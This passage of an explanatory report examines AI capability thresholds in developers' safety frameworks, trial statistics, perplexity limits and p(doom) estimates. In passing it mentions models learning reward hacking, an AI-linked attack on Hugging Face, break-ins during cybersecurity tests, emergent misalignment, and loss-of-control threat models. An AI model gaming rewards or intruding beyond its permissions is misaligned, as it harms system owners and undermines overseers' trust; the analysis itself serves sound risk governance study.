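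A developer could keep a model on its own servers before publishing the weights, so that unexpected failures appear while it can still withdraw the model. This period would have to be long. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, even though it had the transcripts throughout.

Withholding weights also makes some surprises harder to find. Betley and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues used open models to study what had changed inside them. Outsiders can't do this kind of work on a model they can reach only through a company's website. Supervised access for selected researchers would help, but the company may not select the person who would make the next accidental discovery.

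Flexibility means being able to change course easily. Anthropic was able to stop all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble because its customers did not depend on them. A hospital that has rebuilt its admissions around an AI agent can't stop using the agent that quickly unless it keeps the old procedures and enough staff who remember them, and in most years that spending will look wasteful.

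Precautions against unlisted failures are easy to cut. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of exercises that gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, so Anthropic released the version without them. It now regards this as a mistake, because the exercises would probably have made Mythos 5 less prone to the behaviour in the worst incident. It also no longer thinks they were a major cause of the laziness.

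## What capability thresholds can and cannot decide

Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 while preparing a release, when a company has a product ready to sell and nobody can yet prove that it is dangerous. Developers write safety frameworks partly to settle such questions earlier. Each developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous and lists the safeguards it will add if a model has that ability. A capability threshold is the level of ability, measured or judged, that requires the extra safeguards.

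Anthropic published its first framework of capability thresholds in September 2023, and other companies followed with their own. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits these company frameworks with providing a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### From a hazard to a trigger

A threshold takes four steps to build. The example here comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

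1. **Choose a hazard.** People with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
2. **Choose an ability to stand in for it.** The model can "significantly help" such people.
3. **Set a test.** The developer can use written questions, red-teaming or trials with novices.
4. **Decide what a positive result triggers.** Anthropic filters dangerous requests, exempts only users it trusts, pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and protects the model's weights from theft.

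Each step depends on the one before. If written tests exaggerate what a novice can do in a laboratory, as they seem to have done in 2025, the test in step 3 is a poor measure of the ability in step 2. That ability may be a poor measure of the hazard, because nobody knows how many people would try to make a weapon. Two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether the help was significant.

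Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It then replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and because its best tests changed frequently. The change is reasonable when tests go out of date within months, but much of the judgement now comes after the results.

A threshold can be specific without containing a probability. Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers new types of weapon. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to make something at least as destructive as Covid-19. The model would take the place of a specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline does not move with each release. But an assessor has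 to imagine what the team would achieve, and the policy does not state how likely success must be.

### Four frameworks on AI that speeds up AI research

Thresholds for AI research are easier to compare because several of them concern the speed of AI progress. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, the other hazards may arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for.

The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose top level is "Critical", and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act.

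| | What crosses the threshold | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or AI probably helps to double the rate of progress | Cost within a factor of 5; twice the earlier rate |
| **OpenAI ("Critical")** | A superhuman AI researcher, or a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Five times the 2024 rate |
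| **Google DeepMind** | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | None |
| **EU Code** | Each company sets measurable levels for each major risk, including at least one that its model has not reached | None |

If AI tripled the speed of progress, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, while OpenAI would still be well short of "Critical" on its measure of speed. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a threefold increase is substantial. The EU Code would not settle the matter, because it lets the companies set the levels.

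The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can check this figure more easily than anything in the table, but it measures computation, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount.

Even a simple phrase like "double the rate" needs a definition. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples its computing power and also makes its methods three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing. At double the rate, the company gets two such years in one:

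$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

The increase is therefore 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The company rewrote the earlier wording in April 2026 because readers had found it unclear on this point.

### What a trial with 77 people per group can decide

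Numbers make a threshold easier to enforce only if somebody can measure them well enough. Suppose a developer promises new safeguards if a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 5 percentage points. It runs a trial as large as Active Site's, with about 77 people in each group, and 6% succeed without AI. If the success rate with AI is similar, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

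$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94}{77}} \approx 0.075$$

or 7.5 percentage points either way. A trial of this size would detect a true uplift of 15 points nearly four times out of five. It would detect 10 points about half the time and 5 points only about one time in five. Yet an uplift of 5 points would raise the success rate from 6% to 11%, which is almost twice as many successes.

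Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, halving it takes four times as many. A margin of 2 points requires

$$n = 2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}100$$

people in each group. At Active Site's cost per participant, the whole trial would cost about $27 million, though some costs would not grow with the number of people. Even this trial would often miss a true uplift of 2 points. To detect one four times out of five, the developer would need about 2,550 people per group.

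The developer also has to decide in advance how to treat an unclear result, which means deciding where the burden of proof lies. Suppose the two groups do equally well, so that the interval runs from −7.5 to +7.5 points. A developer that adds safeguards only when a trial proves some uplift will not add them, but one that adds them unless the trial rules out an uplift of 5 points will have to, even though the threshold and the data are the same.

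If a model gives no uplift, a trial with about 350 people in each group would have an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of 5 points. That may be too large to run for every model. But a company that refuses to pay for a trial of that size should not get the benefit of the doubt, because that would give companies a good reason to run small trials.

In its essay on the Active Site trial, METR suggests deciding when to start building safeguards separately from when they must work reliably. Teams of engineers probably spent months developing filters for dangerous biology and chemistry questions. A developer that waits for a trial to prove the need will have to delay the release or release the model without filters. An early, uncertain sign of danger can justify building a filter, even if the developer would want better evidence before blocking thousands of legitimate scientists.

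### Limits on ability and limits on harm

A risk threshold limits expected harm, stated as probability and severity, rather than model capabilities. Britain, for example, limits the risk of death from a nuclear plant. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk, which mainly captures whether harm is possible. This proxy often leaves out circumstances such as who the attackers are, so it is hard to judge how strong safeguards need to be.

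Suppose two companies own equally capable models, each of which raises a cyberattack's chance of success from 1% to 2%. Each successful attack does $1 million of damage. One company gives access to a few security firms and expects ten attacks a year by thieves or dishonest staff. The other publishes its model's weights and expects 10,000 a year.

| | Restricted access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
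| Attacks per year | 10 | 10,000 |
| Extra successes per year | 0.1 | 100 |
| **Extra damage per year** | **$100,000** | **$100 million** |

A capability threshold treats the two models the same way, but a regulator applying a limit of $1 million a year would allow the first and stop the second.

But the estimates may be badly wrong. If the total is off by a factor of 16, as it could be in the earlier cyberattack example, the extra damage from the restricted model could be as high as $1.6 million, so the regulator can't be sure the damage is below the limit. The open model would still cause at least $6 million, far above the limit. A risk threshold can therefore decide some cases even when the estimates are very poor, if they are far enough from the limit.

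Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for everyday decisions. This seems right, because testers can measure an ability before release but not next year's attacks. It also lets critics challenge a capability threshold by disputing the calculation behind it.

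Current frameworks contain some elements of a risk threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm is acceptable. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is worded as a risk threshold, referring to additional expected harm "at severe scale". An assessor who took that wording literally would need to know the number of attackers as well as the model's test scores.

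### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Two cases in late 2026 tested how such thresholds work in practice, the first of which concerned hacking. In the April 2025 framework, a model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

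OpenAI had already declined to rule out this rating for GPT-6 Astra. AISI then said that the Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models. The results fit the part of the definition about hardened targets fairly well, but they fit the part about critical systems less well because Zero Energy imitates a company's network and had no active defenders.

OpenAI was right to take the rating seriously before anyone could prove it correct. A developer that demanded a demonstration on many real power stations would get its proof too late, and the demonstration would itself be a serious attack. Under the April 2025 text, the company had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for a "Critical" model. By mid-November it was selling access to GPT-6.2 Astra. The rating leaves open the main question of whether that was wise. The answer depends on how well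 the safeguards work, which a test with the safeguards switched off can't measure.

"Critical" is also the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so if the next model is ten times better at hacking, it will receive the same rating.

### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a number, but measuring progress well enough to use it proved very difficult. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97.

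METR then spent eleven weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimates are based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
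|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The threshold of 2 lies well inside both ranges. More benchmark scores would narrow the confidence interval, but they would not show which analysis to use. METR suggests that the figure is lower when all developers are included either because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration did not happen.

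The data are also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, and that much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

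Anthropic's policy allows the company to "observe or expect" the doubling, so the company does not have to settle this argument. On November 10 it reported in an IPO filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that expectations matter because the research that produced the better models is already over by the time benchmark scores show faster progress.

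Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated November 9 and rates that model as below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the system card's rating concerns a single model, while the announcement concerns the company's future research.

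Acting on a forecast makes sense if the alternative is to act too late. But forecasts are easy to adjust in either direction, so outsiders need to see them. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models. The filing does not name the models Anthropic has in mind or give the size and timing of the acceleration it expects. The claim therefore falls under what Stirling calls uncertainty, and readers can't judge how good the evidence is.

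The consequences of meeting the threshold are also not very definite. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans systematic tests of its models' alignment and unusually ambitious security research. According to Anthropic (2026), the company had already launched its security projects by April, seven months before the threshold that was supposed to trigger them.

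The policy also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. This requirement may not apply yet. Taken literally, the November announcement does not trigger it, because Anthropic thinks its future progress meets the threshold but has not said that any particular model does. METR had already reviewed the August report anyway, but a company less willing to admit reviewers could use this gap to avoid review.

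The threshold also has three parts. The speed of progress must double, automation must plausibly account for a substantial share of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times the old rate, AI contributes about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress would be about 1.7 times the old rate without the other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

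In July Anthropic had changed the definition to exclude one case. Suppose that new computers become scarce and progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, but AI doubles it back to that rate. The company would not have met the threshold, although AI would be responsible for half of the progress. The exclusion makes sense if the fear is that AI progress will accelerate out of control, but less so if the fear is that people will stop understanding how their own company builds its models, which Anthropic also warns about in the filing. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

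### When models outgrow the tests

Rapid progress causes problems for capability thresholds even when everyone agrees on the definition. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that METR's time horizon for AI, at a 50% success rate, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

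Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours. At the current pace, a model that starts at 27 hours will get there in

$$3.6 \times \log_2\frac{100}{27} \approx 6.8 \text{ months}$$

The testers would need tasks of about that length and measurements of how long skilled people take to finish them. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would require 10,000 hours of expert work. If the testers use shorter tasks and the model completes them all, they learn that its ability is above a certain level but not how far above. To use a threshold to show that a model is still safe, the developer needs an upper bound on its ability, which this result does not provide.

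Time horizons also cover some abilities better than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, METR's staff considered none of the models' new ways to evaluate AI useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found that the acceleration in its data was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve.

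Anthropic's two routes to the threshold therefore lead to different conclusions. A model that can't choose a worthwhile experiment can't replace every researcher, but it may still help double the rate of progress by running the experiments that people choose. A company that tested only for complete replacement would have missed most of what happened in 2026. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

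### A limit on perplexity

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that at the end of November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity as a simpler measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

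Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the *n* pieces that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better.

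Perplexity is easy to compute, and nobody has to design harder tasks every few months. A shared limit would also make delay less damaging in the example of the two companies, since a rival could not go ahead either. But perplexity is a poor measure of how a model compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted text better than humans did, though it was not superhuman in any way that would have worried a regulator.

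Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published the company's perplexity figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success.

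The last objection is probably the most important. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way. Models also learn reward hacking during this kind of training, a habit that Anthropic linked to attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The limit could therefore encourage companies to use a riskier method to develop the dangerous abilities it was meant to slow.

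A combination of measures would be harder to evade. A developer might have to stop if its model passed a limit on perplexity, time horizon or a test of hacking. But more triggers would cause more false alarms, and somebody would have to keep the tests up to date. Perplexity would be more useful as one of several warning signs than as the definition of how capable a model may be.

### How the kind of ignorance matters

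Thresholds work best under risk in the strict sense. If a trial can measure the uplift and people agree on what counts as success, the developer can announce the threshold, the number of participants and the burden of proof before the trial starts. Under strict uncertainty, the developer can still measure an ability, but nobody knows at what level it becomes dangerous. The threshold is then a judgement about how much warning the developer needs, and the developer should present it as one.

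Ambiguity causes a different problem because a model's capability may have little to do with the harm. A weak chatbot can give voters the wrong date or treat applicants unfairly as easily as a strong one. Ziosi and colleagues make this point about harms to fundamental rights, which model performance alone does not reveal. Regulators can still set a limit by convention, as they did with the 80% rule for hiring, but it has to apply to what happens to people rather than to what the model can do.

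Under ignorance, a developer can't complete the first step because it has no hazard to choose, but it can still use a general trigger. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a crude measure of danger, but it applies even to models whose dangers nobody has identified. A developer could also begin closer monitoring whenever it trained a much larger model or gave one access to a new kind of system.

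A capability threshold cannot prevent harm caused by the test itself, even when the hazard has been named. A good threshold for hacking ability would not have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, because they happened before anyone could act on the score.

### Whether crude triggers fixed in advance are good enough

Supporters of thresholds can accept most of these criticisms and reply that an inaccurate trigger can still be useful. A smoke alarm goes off for burnt toast as well as for fires, but it still wakes people in time. A company that sets a crude trigger in advance can likewise act before there is proof of danger, and its executives will find it harder to justify a profitable release to themselves.

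In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons for Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, and its policy was to be cautious in that case. Waiting for the Active Site trial would have delayed the decision until 2026, and the result still did not settle the matter. The safeguards include filters that sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions, but the company could loosen them later.

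To leave enough time, the trigger must come well before the dangerous level. If safeguards take six months to build and the relevant ability doubles every 3.6 months, the ability will grow by a factor of

$$2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2$$

before they are ready. The trigger should therefore be at less than a third of the dangerous level. If the doubling time fell to three months, it would have to be at a quarter. Anthropic's first policy had a buffer of this sort, measured in computing power and set at a factor of six. The company dropped it in 2024 because its methods could not support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. That is honest, but a developer that doesn't know how much warning it needs has a reason to choose a larger buffer and not to abandon it.

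The second part of the defence has held up less well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow them unless others do.

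Anthropic gives a serious reason for the change. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. The same argument favoured proceeding when a rival would otherwise build the model first. But Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because keeping it looked likely to become expensive, and a promise constrains commercial judgement only if it holds when keeping it is expensive.

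If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it still promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the danger is contained. Such evidence will be hard to get while several companies release comparable models within months of each other. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if all of those with such models can make similarly strong arguments. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, so the people the threshold should constrain also decide how to apply it.

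The AI research threshold was not really fixed in advance either. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and changed it again in February, April and July 2026 before announcing in November that it had met the threshold. In February 2026, it conceded that ruling out that it had met the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid the threshold, but a company with worse intentions could make the same kinds of change and call them clarifications.

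Written thresholds do make such changes visible. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days later than its policy allowed, and that some had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. If the company had promised only to test its models regularly, it would not have missed a deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. Critics can dispute that decision because they can read both versions of the policy.

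California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a threshold can become an offence. But developers may change their frameworks if they publish the new text and explain why. A stronger rule would let a company tighten a threshold at once but make it wait a year before loosening one. Because tests go out of date quickly, the company would sometimes have to keep a bad threshold for months. That would do some harm, but probably less than letting a developer relax the rule for a model it has already trained.

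## What probability-of-doom estimates can support

The companies' thresholds mostly don't include a probability of catastrophe. Many researchers do give a figure for p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

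The estimate spread quickly, but reports differed on its deadline and conditions. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post accurately but soon afterwards gives the deadline as 2030. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same chance by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and that the 10% applies without proper safeguards. The words Shendruk quotes do not include that condition. If the 10% did apply only without adequate safeguards, and such safeguards had an even chance of arriving and removed the danger completely, the overall probability would be 5%.

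Other people's figures change in the same way. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as estimating a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction. Scribner explains that some people use "doom" only for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

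In November, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) covered a warning by Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. "Risk to humanity" could mean extinction or something much milder. Jurkovic's 50% estimate is compatible with the review's conclusion that the risk was low, because the review assessed models that already existed.

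### Gut feelings and surveys

Most of these numbers are direct judgements, made without a calculation that anyone else could check. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance at 10% to 20%, but according to Scribner he also says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list estimates from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) and below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). They note that many people don't say what period their estimate covers, so two people who agree could give very different figures if one means this decade and the other means all time.

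Surveys remove some of this confusion by asking many people the same question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 14.4%. AI Impacts also asked some respondents about the same outcome from any AI-related cause, with no deadline, and others about that outcome from a failure to control AI. The median was 5% for any cause and 10% for a failure to control AI. Since a failure to control AI is one of the AI-related causes, it can't be more likely than all of them together, so the wording must have affected the answers, unless the two groups happened to differ.

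The definition of the outcome matters even more. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026 for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. Its definition of a catastrophe comes from *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*.

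| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts | Catastrophe, including over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | At least 10% in each of 18 areas out of 24 |
| LEAP experts | AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 2050 | 2% |

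The panels also seem to disagree with each other. LEAP experts thought that if the smaller event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance of it by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance overall. In the Delphi study, 18 areas each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe over a similar period. If the areas were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

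The areas are surely not independent, since one event could count in several of them. The definitions also differ, but the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths, compared with LEAP's 50, should have made its probabilities lower. Experts who consider one danger at a time may give each a 10% chance that seems reasonable on its own, without checking what the total implies.

Even a careful survey can be misreported. One question asked forecasters to predict how the panel would later describe the state of AI, but the first version of *Introducing LEAP* presented their answers as the probabilities of the different states. The institute revised it after readers noticed the mistake.

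### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to do better than surveys. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions from June to October 2022, over four stages of deliberation. Participants explained their reasons in writing and tried to persuade one another. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the long-term questions, so they rewarded forecasters who correctly predicted other people's forecasts.

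| Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, despite months of argument and financial incentives. Rewarding people for predicting others' answers may push them toward whatever answer seems popular, so the remaining gap is probably a real difference in belief.

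In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute later scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But both groups had expected far more progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air than there was, so they had not underestimated technology in general.

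Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. The most important result for p(doom) is that the correlation between accuracy and beliefs about extinction was close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others.

The same errors continued after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. If the superforecasters' extinction estimates depended on slow progress, this is a reason to raise them. The LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at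 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Applying the same fivefold increase to the superforecasters' 0.38% would give 1.9%, not far from the AI experts' 3%. But the superforecasters had presumably already allowed for some chance of rapid progress, so the right correction is likely to be smaller.

### Chains of steps

Another way to estimate the probability of doom is to multiply the probabilities of successive steps, as in the three-step argument for loss of control. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described six steps, from the possibility of building powerful goal-directed AI by 2070 to a permanent loss of human power that counts as a catastrophe. His estimates for the steps were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

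The total is very sensitive to the estimates. Six steps at 50% and six at 80% give

$$0.5^6 \approx 1.6\% \qquad\qquad 0.8^6 \approx 26\%$$

Two people could call every step "fairly likely" and end up with answers that differ by a factor of 17.

The result also depends on how doubts about the steps are related. Suppose someone thinks each of the six steps has either a 20% or an 80% chance but has no idea which, so each step averages 50%. If the doubts are unrelated, the average for the whole chain is still 1.6%, but about two times in three the true figure is around 0.4% or less, and a few very dangerous possibilities account for most of the average. If one unknown fact, such as how hard AI is to control, makes all six steps likely or all six unlikely, the average for the chain rises to 13%, even though each step still averages 50%.

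Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can underestimate the total risk for two reasons. First, splitting an event into more steps tends to lower the total, because people hesitate to write 99% even for a step that is nearly certain. Ten steps that are each 99% likely give about 90%, but someone who cautiously writes 90% for each gets 35%. Second, a chain covers only one route to the outcome. If there are other routes, including some that nobody has described, the total is too low however carefully someone estimated the steps.

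### AI forecasters

By 2026, some forecasters were AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a typical one as an ordinary frontier model with extra software that guides it through a long research process. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that four such models update weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

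The table compares the first results, from September 10, with those of the LEAP experts. Both concern an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, though the two questions were worded slightly differently.

| Deadline | AI forecasters | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | — |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

In the models' estimates, the danger seems to grow quickly. The figures imply a chance of 0.01% over the first year, then about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030 and about 0.28% a year for the following two decades. The estimates also differ between models. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

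Harford (2026) brought these results to a wider audience in *The problem with P(doom)*. He gives the figure for 2050 as less than 5%, but it is 6% in the launch post. He may have used a later reading, since the dashboard changes every week, although his 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause matches the launch post.

One of the models matched the superforecasters in July on ForecastBench, the institute's own test, which is a reason to trust the models' forecasts. But researchers can score such a test only on questions with known answers, and in the 2022 tournament accuracy on such questions was unrelated to beliefs about extinction. The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about p(doom), and can look up the latest expert forecasts. Agreement between four models and the experts would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement from four people who had formed their views independently.

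One clear advantage of AI forecasters is that fatigue doesn't limit how many questions they can answer. The institute can ask them about losses of many sizes, from those that happen most years to the death of a tenth of humanity, and check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. Harford points out that we might learn something about the larger risks from the smaller losses.

### One average or another

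Someone with several estimates has to decide how to combine them. Suppose three experts put p(doom) at 0.1%, 3% and 30%. Their arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{0.1\% + 3\% + 30\%}{3} \approx 11\%$$

Another method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three together and takes the cube root. This geometric mean of the odds is

$$\sqrt[3]{\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{0.03}{0.97} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7}} \approx 0.0237$$

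which corresponds to a probability of 2.3%. The same three opinions therefore give 11%, 3% (the median) or 2.3%.

The most worried expert largely determines the arithmetic mean. If the least worried expert's estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.5% and the median would stay at 3%. The choice between the two means depends on how the experts' estimates relate to the truth, which nobody has established for AI. The arithmetic mean makes sense if exactly one expert understands the problem and nobody knows which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, with errors that are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

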